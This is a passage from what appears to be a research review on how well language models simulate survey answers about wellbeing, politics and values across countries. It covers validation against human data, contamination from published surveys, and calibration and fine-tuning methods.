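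People are also inconsistent, as the last row of the table shows. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for GPT-5.4. Without this noise, 80% of people on average would choose the more popular life in a pair, but the noise lowers this to 71%. A predictor that always picked the more popular life would therefore be right about 71% of the time, and GPT-5.4 came close to that limit.

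The researchers estimate that the model correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be much lower. But the calculation treats the answers for the remaining pairs as random guesses, half of which would be right by luck.

This is an achievement because the popular choice is often not obvious. The stories differ in dozens of details, and one person may live longer while the other earns more. The model could not have copied the answers, because the researchers collected its choices before publishing any results. Schwartzstein (2025) had publicly registered the human study for *Living Large or Long* in March 2025, so GPT-5.4 might have seen a description of it, but it must have inferred from other text what Americans tend to prefer. For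 someone who can ask only one source about each pair, GPT-5.4 is a better guide to the popular choice than a randomly chosen American.

In the 70–30 example, such a model is wrong about every person who prefers life B, whereas a random stranger would agree with them 30% of the time. A population simulated this way would choose A unanimously. The paper includes four samples of GPT-5.4's reasoning about an illustrative pair of lives, one of them the folk musician's. All four favoured the other life, which was longer, better paid and included a marriage. Most Americans may well agree, but the samples don't indicate who would rather have been the musician.

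The researchers added profiles to see whether the model could adapt its choices to the person. The first version gave age, gender, marital status and number of children. The second also gave the respondent's answers to eight attitude questions, such as how important a long life and financial comfort were to them.

| Correlation with people's choices | No profile | Demographics | Demographics and attitudes |
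|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.356 |
| With reasoning | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.331 |

The profiles changed many of GPT-5.4's choices but hardly improved its accuracy. Wang's experiments had shown something similar with much smaller models. The attitudes in particular might have been expected to help, since they bear directly on the choice and people's answers about them were fairly stable from one round to the next.

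### What a longer life is worth

To measure how much each feature mattered, the researchers fitted the same regression to people's choices and to GPT-5.4's. The table gives the size of each feature's effect on GPT-5.4's choices, where 1 means the same effect as on people's choices.

| | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
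| Good health | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Year of birth | 2.37 | 0.66 |

The last two rows are unreliable because those effects were very weak among people. The other numbers partly reflect noise, since random answers weaken every effect in the human data. Dividing each number by the one for income removes this problem and expresses the effect in terms of income. For length of life, 1.84 ÷ 1.27 is about 1.4, so GPT-5.4 would give up roughly 1.4 times as much income as people would for a longer life.

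| Value in terms of income, compared with people's | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

The researchers emphasise that the immediate answers came within 50% of the human values and that the differences were not statistically significant. This description is generous, because the margin of error for longer life runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it. The paper compares values only in relative terms and gives no dollar amounts.

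The evidence is stronger for the stories as a whole. The researchers estimated how attractive each story was apart from its five random features, again in terms of income. On their scale, a story worth 0.5 more than average is as attractive as an average one with about 65% more income. When the model answered immediately, the estimates from people's choices accounted for 84% of the variation in the estimates from the model's choices. The slope was 1.00, meaning that a story rated one unit higher in the human estimates was, on average, also one unit higher in the model's. With reasoning, the figures were 58% and 1.28. These estimates reflect relationships, careers, hobbies and community life, which are close to what wellbeing researchers call components of wellbeing. With only 28 stories, though, the researchers could not separate the value of a marriage from that of a career.

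Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at valuing the features of a life. Among six older or smaller OpenAI models also tested, the value placed on a longer life ranged from 72% below the human figure, for GPT-4o mini, to 42% above it, for o3. GPT-4o was only 5% below. Accuracy in predicting choices was a poor guide to which values to trust, because o3 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning predicted choices equally well, yet o3 overvalued a longer life by 42% and GPT-5.4 by 126%. A researcher without human data would have had no good way to choose between them.

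The order of the stories also influenced GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. Randomising the order stopped this effect from distorting the averages, but the effect still makes a single answer less trustworthy.

The experiment provides no evidence about other countries, because all the respondents were American and the model was told to answer as an American. A model that gave the American majority's choice for everyone in the world would have done just as well. To detect this error, researchers would need pairs of lives on which majorities in different countries disagree.

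### Ideal families and expected lifespans

*AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, compares family ideals in China and the United States using factorial surveys, in which people rate short descriptions whose details vary systematically. In the human data, 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated descriptions of families. The researchers gave the same descriptions and instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and English and Chinese versions of DeepSeek, along with profiles based on real respondents.

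The models usually got the direction and relative importance of each feature right. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But they gave harmony and respect too much weight, as if these were moral requirements for a good family. They also understated the differences between groups and missed differences between men's and women's responses. Their ratings varied less than people's, as is common in other simulated answers, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6.

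These errors would make family ideals look less controversial than they are. Peng and colleagues' conference summary describes the two countries together, so it doesn't show how well the models captured the differences between Chinese and American ideals.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Social Science Research with LLM-Generated Synthetic Respondents*, Li, Chen and colleagues studied responses in English, Spanish and German to a question about how long people expect to live. Respondents rate their chance of living past a certain age, from 0 to 100, and explain the rating in their own words. The human answers came from an online panel of 1,793 people and a consumer survey of 506. When a model had to predict the rating from the explanation alone, it was off by 15% on average, and its answers varied less than people's.

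That result is hard to judge without knowing the error from guessing the average every time. Having the person's own reasons made the model's task easier than most simulations, but about 20% of the explanations did not support the rating they were meant to explain, which made it harder. Expecting a long life is also different from valuing one, so the study is better evidence of how models interpret reasons than of what people want.

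### Psychological needs and the structure of answers

Some psychologists argue that everyone needs three things to live well: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being good at what one does) and relatedness (being close to other people). In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play invented people with varied backgrounds and answer questionnaires about these needs and about values. They conclude that the model has consistent implicit theories about how different people would answer. The main figures appear in a summary, also titled *Beyond Words*, by Symanto, a company that sells related software. The study used 7,290 profiles, each combining gender, stage of life, education, income and cultural background with scores on five personality traits.

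The main test concerned factor structure, meaning which questions people tend to answer alike. Imagine a questionnaire with four statements:

1. I have people I can rely on.
2. There are people who care about me.
3. I decide for myself how to live.
4. My daily life reflects my own choices.

People who agree with the first statement will usually agree with the second, and likewise for the third and fourth. The two pairs are less closely related, because someone can have a loving family and little freedom. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses correlations between answers to find such groups of questions. Each group is called a factor, and a question's loading measures how strongly its answers follow that factor.

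In human data from four countries, the 24 questions about needs form six factors, one for the satisfaction and one for the frustration of each of three needs. GPT-4o's answers formed the same six factors, with every question in the right group. The researchers then added questions about two new needs, excitement and transcendence (connection to something larger than oneself), and the answers fell cleanly into ten factors.

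A model could do this from the wording alone. Statements 1 and 2 mean nearly the same thing, so any consistent respondent will answer them alike. Suppose a program gives each simulated person one random number for closeness and another for freedom, and answers every statement with the number for its topic. Its answers will form the right two factors but contain no information about anyone's needs. The new needs show that GPT-4o was not just repeating published results, but similar wording could still explain its answers, because questions written to measure excitement will resemble one another.

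Wording is probably only part of the explanation, though. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models received 816 people's answers to a personality questionnaire and filled in nine other questionnaires as those people. The correlations between questionnaires followed the human pattern closely (R² above 0.89), much more closely than similarity in meaning would predict. The models apparently had some information about which traits go together, although it may have come from psychology papers in their training text.

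GPT-4o did less well on values. A standard psychological theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. According to Symanto, the model reproduced seven of nine compatibilities but only seven of twelve conflicts, and it was particularly weak on conflicts involving social change and minority worldviews. It also associated women and non-binary people too readily with caring values.

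Cultural background made almost no difference to the simulated answers, which is the most important result for comparing countries. This might be right for needs, if they are universal. It is much less plausible for values, on which surveys find large differences, such as the American preference for freedom and the Jordanian preference for security. The profiles were invented, so there were no matching human answers to show how large the differences should have been.

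### What two psychometric audits found

Two audits from 2026 apply the tests of psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological characteristics, more strictly to synthetic respondents. In the first, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, education, job level and recent changes at their workplace. Because the questions are about work rather than needs, the results are only indirect evidence on the needs study.

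The audit measures how well two sets of factors match with a statistic called Tucker's congruence:

congruence = Σ(*a* × *b*) ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

Here *a* and *b* are the human and simulated loadings of the same question. A value of 1 means the two patterns are identical apart from their overall size. But the congruence can also be high by accident. If four questions have human loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and a model gives them in reverse order (0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8), the congruence is still 0.87. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the simulated question labels 500 times to estimate the congruence expected by chance.

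| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Expected by chance | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

The models clearly reproduced the structure of the work performance questionnaire, apart from seven whose answers gave no usable factor solution. Average congruence was even higher for engagement, but ten models did no better than chance. High congruence alone therefore doesn't show whether a model reproduced the structure or matched it by accident.

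The models' answers also often failed to distinguish between related ideas. Each questionnaire has several parts, on topics such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the human data, 33% of pairs of parts were too closely related to count as separate, compared with an average of 67% in the models' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, without having tested it, that a model forms one impression of a person, such as "hardworking", and answers every question to fit it. On a wellbeing questionnaire, the same tendency could merge freedom, competence and close relationships into a general impression that someone's life is going well.

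That seems to contradict the cleanly separated factors in the needs study. The profiles may explain the difference, because Chulvi and colleagues gave GPT-4o five personality scores per person, which can vary independently, while the Lithuanian profiles contained mostly demographic facts. Two other studies that supplied information about personality or values also found well-organised answers. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the personality profiles of real people, and its answers had an even more distinct factor structure than those people's own answers. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found that ordinary prompts did not produce a human-like population, but telling the model which value each person emphasised produced correlations close to the human ones.

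*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) goes further by drawing each simulated person's underlying traits from the correlations found in human data. The answers had an average congruence of about 0.85 with the human structure of personality on questions that were not part of the model's training. In all these studies, much of the variety came from information the researchers supplied. A researcher who wants to discover how people in an unfamiliar country differ would not have that information.

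Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also combined five measures, including the distributions of answers and the correlations between questions, into a similarity score from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82 without using a language model, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89. The models reproduced some group differences. When the researchers switched only a person's job level between employee and manager, the answers almost always shifted in the same direction as in the human data, and by about the right amount.

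The second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 47 ordinary language models on the same data in October 2026. In 5 of 10 product lines, the latest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one, and no line clearly improved. The audit also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that gives a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of writing text. Averaged over all respondents, their probabilities came much closer to the real distributions of answers than single rounded answers did. As predictions for individuals, they were worse than using the answer frequencies of other respondents, mainly because the averaged probabilities still differed from those frequencies.

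The profiles also contain very little information about how a person answers. Even a regression fitted to real employees' profiles and answers improved on the answer frequencies by only 1.0%. A second sample of 100 real employees had a lower similarity score than the best models, so at this sample size the score can't show whether a model is better or worse than a new group of people.

### Answers in people's own words

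All these methods start from a researcher's idea of what matters. The life stories contain what a research assistant thought to include, and the needs questionnaire covers needs that psychologists had already named. With an open question, people can mention things the researchers hadn't thought of.

Pew Research Center (2021) asked 18,850 adults in the United States and 16 other advanced economies, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" They answered in their own words and languages. Their answers are an obvious benchmark for synthetic respondents, but no published study appears to have used them. There also seems to be no other study that simulates open-ended answers about what makes life good and compares them with human answers from several countries.

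*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) observes that most simulations use multiple-choice or short answers, partly because these are easy to score. It argues that open questions are most useful when researchers don't know the range of possible answers. *SocioBench* (2025), a benchmark based on surveys from many countries, excludes open-ended questions.

The evidence from other subjects is mostly discouraging. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, compared simulated open-ended answers with about 1,000 from an American survey panel. Their title slide adds "But, they can", so they evidently think models can overcome the problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical human answer had 12 words and one theme, while the typical model answer had 31 words and four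 themes. The models' answers were also more alike. Nearly 30% of people wanted their data deleted, but only 11% of the model answers mentioned this.

A similar habit would badly distort a study of the good life. If a model mentions family, health, work and friends in almost every answer, all four will seem important to nearly everyone, even in a country where most people name only one. To test for this, the same coders should sort human and simulated answers by topic, without knowing which are which, and then compare how often each topic comes up in each country. They should also count the topics in each answer and look for human answers that the model never gives. Pew's results have been public since November 2021, so current models may have been trained on them. The test would therefore need newly collected answers, preferably including some from poorer countries.

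## Tests against surveys the models could not have seen

Most country comparisons so far used surveys whose results were already public, so a model's training text may have contained the answers it was tested on. This problem is called contamination. A model that gives the right average for Colombia may have inferred it from other writing about life there, or it may be reproducing a published table, and its score is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers need human answers that were still unpublished when the model gave its own.

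### Which results contamination could flatter

The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey release their data, and reports and news articles repeat the main figures. Those figures are mostly averages for countries and large groups, so contamination is mainly a risk for tests of country-level accuracy. It could have raised Wang's between-country correlations and the accuracy of the climate estimates for 125 countries. It could also explain why GPT-5.6 Terra estimated the age gap in loneliness almost perfectly for France and Italy.

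Individual answers are harder to reproduce from memory. The data files store each respondent as a row of number codes, and a model would have to match a written profile to one row among tens of thousands. Published reports do describe how satisfaction varies with income or health, but a model can apply such a pattern to new people, so learning it is closer to gaining useful knowledge than to memorizing answers.

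Contamination can't explain poor results, though. The older models in the 64-country benchmark predicted almost no difference between countries even though the real figures were public, and the task would hardly have been easier with unseen data.

The problem is most serious for countries and years with no survey, where simulation would be most useful. Suppose a model's country averages are off by 0.3 points where its training text included survey results, and by 1 point where it didn't. Researchers can check the model only in countries with surveys, so they will measure an error of 0.3 and may expect the same elsewhere. A similar problem arises when a country has just been through a war or a financial crisis, because the published figures describe how people felt before it.

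Waiting for the next wave of a survey doesn't fully solve this, because a country's average may change little between waves. Imagine three countries:

| | Last wave | New wave |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Country B | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Country C | 5.1 | 5.3 |

A model that repeated the old averages would be off by only 0.3 points on average and have a between-country correlation of 0.94, but it would miss the sharp fall in country B, which is the new survey's main finding. A fair test has to check whether the model predicts the new results better than the last wave's figures do, and whether it predicts the changes.

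### New questions for Americans

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has published several tests using newly collected answers. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* (Morris, Leff and Enns) compared simulated answers with answers from a nationally representative sample of 1,500 adults. The simulation came fairly close on the most commonly asked poll questions but failed on subgroups and on most new questions. Switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding information about voter turnout and attitudes did not reliably help.

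The company then built the strongest simulation it could, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The simulation recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but still failed on almost everything else and on subgroups.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but the pattern could also arise because people write more about the subjects that pollsters keep asking about. A model could then learn the state of opinion from people's arguments without having seen a poll. In either case, good results on familiar questions are a poor guide to results on new ones. Life satisfaction is a much more familiar question than what people in a particular country think makes a life go well, and a model that did well on the first could easily do badly on the second.

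In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had a model predict each person's answers from demographic facts. One question was about taking a break from digital devices for one's wellbeing. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions.

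Pew Research Center, which conducts polls but does not sell them, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls with digital twins and found that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly. Any contamination from earlier polls should have helped the models, so they would probably have done even worse without it.

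The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A left-wing lean in the models might explain the errors for Republicans, but it would hardly explain those for Black adults, most of whom vote for Democrats. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

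As in earlier simulations, giving each person a single best guess could produce both faults. If 60% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, and a model gives every person their group's most common answer, simulated support will be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

More information about each person doesn't seem to remove the problem. Researchers at Prolific, the recruitment website, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and had an AI interview them. They then simulated the answers with no facts about the person, with demographic facts, and with the full interview transcripts added. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that they concluded simulation is suitable for exploring a subject and getting a sense of direction, but can't replace measurement.

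The largest test of digital twins is probably by Peng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied family ideals. It covered 19 pre-registered studies, in which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The online research catalogue *synthetic respondents* lists an average correlation of 0.20 between twins and the people they represent, over 164 outcomes. Wang's regression on five demographic facts did about as well on European questions, although the two sets of questions are too different for a close comparison.

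### Simulations that agree with themselves

Someone with no human answers to check against might repeat the simulation and trust the results if they stay the same. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr (2026) tested whether this is safe in *Re-fielding Replicability of Silicon Sample-based Marketing Research*. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, recruiting a new group of people through Prolific each time. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study has 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

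The researchers generated the synthetic respondents in three ways: in one batch from a single prompt, one after another so that each respondent built on the earlier ones, or in two stages, where the model first invented a varied set of people and then expanded it into a larger sample. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), gives the results. The figures are pass rates, so 1 would mean the waves agreed on every check.

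| | Agreement between repeated waves |
|---|---|
| Human samples | 0.87 |
| Two-stage generation | 0.86 |
| One after another | 0.75 |
| Single batch | 0.59 |

The best synthetic samples were almost exactly as consistent when repeated as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. Two groups of people agreed with each other far more often than that, so chance differences between samples can't explain much of the shortfall. The more elaborate methods greatly improved consistency but improved accuracy much less.

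Stability also varied with the type of question. Demographics and broad preferences changed little from week to week, but perceptions of products, multi-question scales and relationships between variables were less stable. A study of wellbeing would depend heavily on such scales and relationships.

Three weeks is also a short period. Verasight's researchers cite a 2024 paper by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt gave different results over three months. A company can change or withdraw a model at any time, so a simulation that gives identical results each time it is run this month may not do so next year.

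### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections are useful for testing simulations because their results come on a fixed date and no model can have seen them beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 competitive races. The researchers drew 1,000 profiles for each state and asked GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, for the probability that each person would vote for each side. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with the preliminary results and polling averages from the same day.

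| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss in the margin (root mean square error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. It combines the lean that all the forecasts share with the errors particular to each race:

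(root mean square error)² = (average lean)² + (spread of the remaining errors)²

The remaining error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and about 5.1 for the polls. Measured in squared error, about 65% of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger lean. With only 14 races, some of the rest could be due to chance.

Verasight has a commercial interest in human surveys doing better, but it has published its method and anyone can check the election results. Some features of the test favoured the simulation. The researchers adjusted the mix of profiles to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's measure of current party loyalties, so the simulation already drew on real votes and a real survey. GPT-6-sol could not have seen the results of the races it was tested on, but it may have seen early polls of them. The comparison favoured the human side because it used an average of several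 polls, which is usually more accurate than the single poll most researchers would be thinking of replacing.

The simulation usually got the direction of differences between demographic groups right, but it made them too small. The differences it predicted correlated at 0.79 with those in a large poll of voters. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, who have no firm party loyalty for a model to rely on. Pew's simulation made the differences between groups too large.

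Another simulation of the same midterms, covering the House of Representatives, leaned in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their synthetic voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The extra detail moved the estimates towards the Democrats, as the polls suggested it should, but much too far, producing a Democratic lead of 18.7 points against 8.7 in the polling average. The true error was probably less than 10 points, because Keeter (2026) found in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that real polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Still, one simulation was too Republican and the other apparently too Democratic, so a researcher can't assume that all models lean the same way and subtract a standard amount.

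### Results from companies that sell simulations

Companies that sell synthetic panels report much better results. In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*, StatSocial claims that its digital twins have an average error of 3.3 points over 30 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical online panels of volunteers. Its main example is the 2024 presidential election, in which the twins put Donald Trump at 49.2% and he received 49.9%. But the benchmarks were already published, so some of the accuracy could come from the model having seen the results in training.

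Electric Twin, another such company, has stronger evidence because its study used newly collected human answers. The polling firm Stack Data Strategy ran the same survey on several online platforms with the same quotas. CMOtech UK reports that the synthetic answers fell within the range of the human samples on most questions.

But that range was very wide. Voting intention differed by as much as 20 percentage points between platforms, and the platforms differed significantly on all seven main questions. If the true figure was in the middle of a 20-point range, a simulation could be off by 10 points and still fall within it. The study is a better argument against cheap online samples than for synthetic ones.

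It does raise a fair objection to the other tests, which treat one human sample as the truth. Some of the answers in that sample may come from AI, since Pew Research Center warned in 2026 that some people use it to fake survey responses at scale. A simulation will match a survey containing fake responses more closely, and so look more accurate than it is. A test should therefore use carefully drawn samples, preferably with some face-to-face interviews.

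### What this implies for wellbeing in other countries

Nearly all these tests took place in the United States and concerned politics or products. Models are trained on more text about Americans than about most other populations, which in this respect should make the tests easier. Failures there suggest that models may also do badly in countries with less text. Party loyalty also predicts a person's vote far better than any known set of facts predicts their life satisfaction, so individual answers about wellbeing should be harder to simulate.

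Wellbeing may be easier to predict in another respect. Opinions about a candidate can change in a few weeks, but average life satisfaction may stay nearly the same for years, in which case an old figure is a good forecast. None of these American tests involves ranking countries or estimating the gaps between them, so we can't use an error of 8.3 points in a Senate race to estimate the likely error for Kenya's life satisfaction.

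Researchers could test the models directly by publishing dated predictions before a new wellbeing survey of many countries comes out. They would also need to register the exact model, prompts, answer scale and number of runs. The model should not have access to web search, because survey teams sometimes release early findings. If the survey is changing its method, as the European Social Survey will when it stops using face-to-face interviews as its standard, researchers should also register how their predictions account for the change.

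Researchers don't know whom to profile for a new survey until it ends. To predict country averages, they could build profiles from census figures. To test predictions for individuals, the survey's organisers could release respondents' background facts first and withhold their answers until researchers have submitted the simulated ones. Withholding the answers would prevent contamination and stop researchers from trying many prompts and reporting only the best.

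Researchers should then compare the predictions with the last wave's averages and with the regional average adjusted for GDP per head, which beat the language model in Wang's study. Countries in their first survey have no last wave to copy, and they should be scored separately because they are the closest available substitute for places with no survey at all. The registration should also cover the spread of answers, the share of people who answer 4 or below, and a few new questions about what makes a life go well.

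Parts of this already exist. Along with the Senate forecasts, Verasight simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey that had not yet come out. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes a general framework that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing to check whether a model reproduces the range of opinions within a group. Extending either to wellbeing would mainly require the organisers of an international survey to share the list of countries and questions early and keep the answers private for a few weeks.

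## Combining simulated answers with human ones

Besides testing a simulation against human answers, a researcher can write those answers into the profiles, use them to set how widely the simulated answers should vary, train the model on them, or use them to measure the model's error and subtract it. All of these methods require some fieldwork, so their value depends on how much further fieldwork they save.

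### Profiles built from people's values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) described people by their values, because age, education and income reveal little about what a person believes. The descriptions were based on the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. A language model turned each person's answers to these questions into short descriptions, which together formed a profile. The model under test used the profile to give a probability for each possible answer to a new question, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the people sampled from a society.

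They tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the World Values Survey. The questions covered life satisfaction, health, perceived freedom, and how important family, friends, leisure, work and religion are to people, which is close to asking about the components of wellbeing. The ten societies were the United Kingdom and nine at the edges of the map: Colombia, Ghana, Iceland, Japan, Jordan, Moldova, Puerto Rico, Sweden and Taiwan.

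Given only a country name or demographic facts, the models predicted the British averages fairly well but did much worse on less represented societies. Value profiles reduced the error for most combinations of model and society. The error fell most in places such as Ghana, which narrowed the gap between well-represented and poorly represented societies. Adding nationality made a large difference to demographic profiles but only a modest one to value profiles. Value profiles also worked much better than giving the model the same people's survey answers directly.

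The choice of societies probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Knowing people's values should help most at the edges of the map, where those values are unusual, and might help less for a country near the middle. The main results also average over all 35 questions, so they don't show how much the predictions of life satisfaction improved.

That improvement might not come from values. The standard version of the map uses ten questions, one of which asks how happy the person is. The test questions include the next three in the questionnaire (on health, freedom and life satisfaction) but not the happiness question itself, which suggests that the profiles included it. If so, the models could predict life satisfaction partly from the person's own happiness rating, which is much easier than predicting it from values.

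The bigger limitation is that the profiles come from people who have already taken the survey. A researcher with value profiles for Ghana also has those Ghanaians' life satisfaction scores and does not need to simulate them. The method is more useful for a question the survey did not ask. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few profiles and then levelled off, so a small survey of values could supply enough profiles. But a researcher who interviews a few dozen Ghanaians about their values could also ask them the new question.

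In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) made simulated people more varied without copying anyone's answers. They randomly drew how closely each simulated American follows politics, which of six basic values matter to them, and on which issues they depart from their party. They gave the most departures to those who follow politics least, in line with research on real voters.

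With ordinary profiles, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. The usual remedies, raising the temperature or adding a life story, weaken these correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random, which shows when a researcher asks the same question twice. When real people answered again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. For simulated people with the usual remedies, the figure was 14.9% to 18.1% on one of the models, Qwen. With the random traits it was 7.4%, and correlations between unrelated issues were only about 1.1 times the human ones.

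This method still needs human data, because Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match real survey totals, both overall and within each party. They tested it only on American political surveys. To adapt it to wellbeing, a researcher would have to know which traits make people in similar circumstances differ in satisfaction, and how common those traits are in each country. Random traits also can't improve predictions for a particular person, since they have nothing to do with that person.

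### Widening the spread without moving the average

Value profiles reduced compression but left the simulated answers much less varied than human ones. The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely answers more likely. On a rating scale, though, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle, so the researcher gains a better spread and loses accuracy on the country average. Abels and colleagues add a second factor that puts the average back:

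*q* ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) · exp(*βr*)

Here *p* is the model's probability for an answer, *r* is that answer's number on the scale, and *q* is the adjusted probability. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. *β* shifts probability towards high answers if it is positive and towards low answers if it is negative. For any *T*, a simple search finds the *β* that restores the original average.

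Suppose a model gives these probabilities for a question with a scale from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 8% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 3.68 | 0.70 |
| *T* = 2 | 7.2% | 14.4% | 22.8% | 39.5% | 16.1% | 3.43 | 1.29 |
| *T* = 2, *β* ≈ 0.21 | 4.2% | 10.4% | 20.3% | 43.3% | 21.8% | 3.68 | 1.11 |

With *T* = 2, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling. The answer 4 has a probability of 0.60, whose square root is 0.775, and dividing that by the sum of all five square roots (1.962) gives 39.5%. The variance nearly doubles, but the mean falls by a quarter of a point. Setting *β* to about 0.21 restores the mean and keeps most of the extra variance.

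The researcher still has to choose *T*. For each question, Abels and colleagues chose the value that worked best on all the other questions, so they never used the human answers they were trying to match. The adjusted distributions were much closer to the human ones. A country without a survey would have no human answers from which to choose *T*, and a value borrowed from elsewhere might not fit.

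The adjustment also preserves any error in the average. If real people in the example average 3.2, the simulated mean stays at 3.68, even though the spread around it is more realistic. The adjustment also can't widen the spread much when the model is almost certain of an extreme answer, as with GPT-5.4's almost unanimous answers about benefits fraud in Singapore. If the mean is 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.3. This is less of a problem for life satisfaction, because its average is usually well away from the ends of the scale.

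### Training a model on survey results

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on country-level survey results. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, training pushed the model's probability for that option towards 30%. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that such models also work on questions and countries outside the training data, but Abels and colleagues say fine-tuned models do less well on new questions.

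Training on individual answers can further compress the spread of a model's answers. Ziaei fine-tuned a version of Llama on 100,000 answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries, then tested it on six other questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread fell from 64% to 50% of the human spread. For Nigeria, it fell to only 11%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time with no spread, so the training had moved the model towards that strategy.

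Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country gave it. This reward favors always giving the most common answer over reproducing the human mix. Suppose 60% of people answer 4 and 40% answer 2. A model that always answers 4 gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that copies the human mix gets only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With this reward, the spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%. Training on the shares themselves, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the target is the whole distribution.

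Raising the temperature to 1 after fine-tuning barely changed the spread. Ziaei then took 5% of the answers from a different model without the survey training. This raised the overall spread from 51% to 62% and Nigeria's from 13% to 36%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Correcting the average with a human sample

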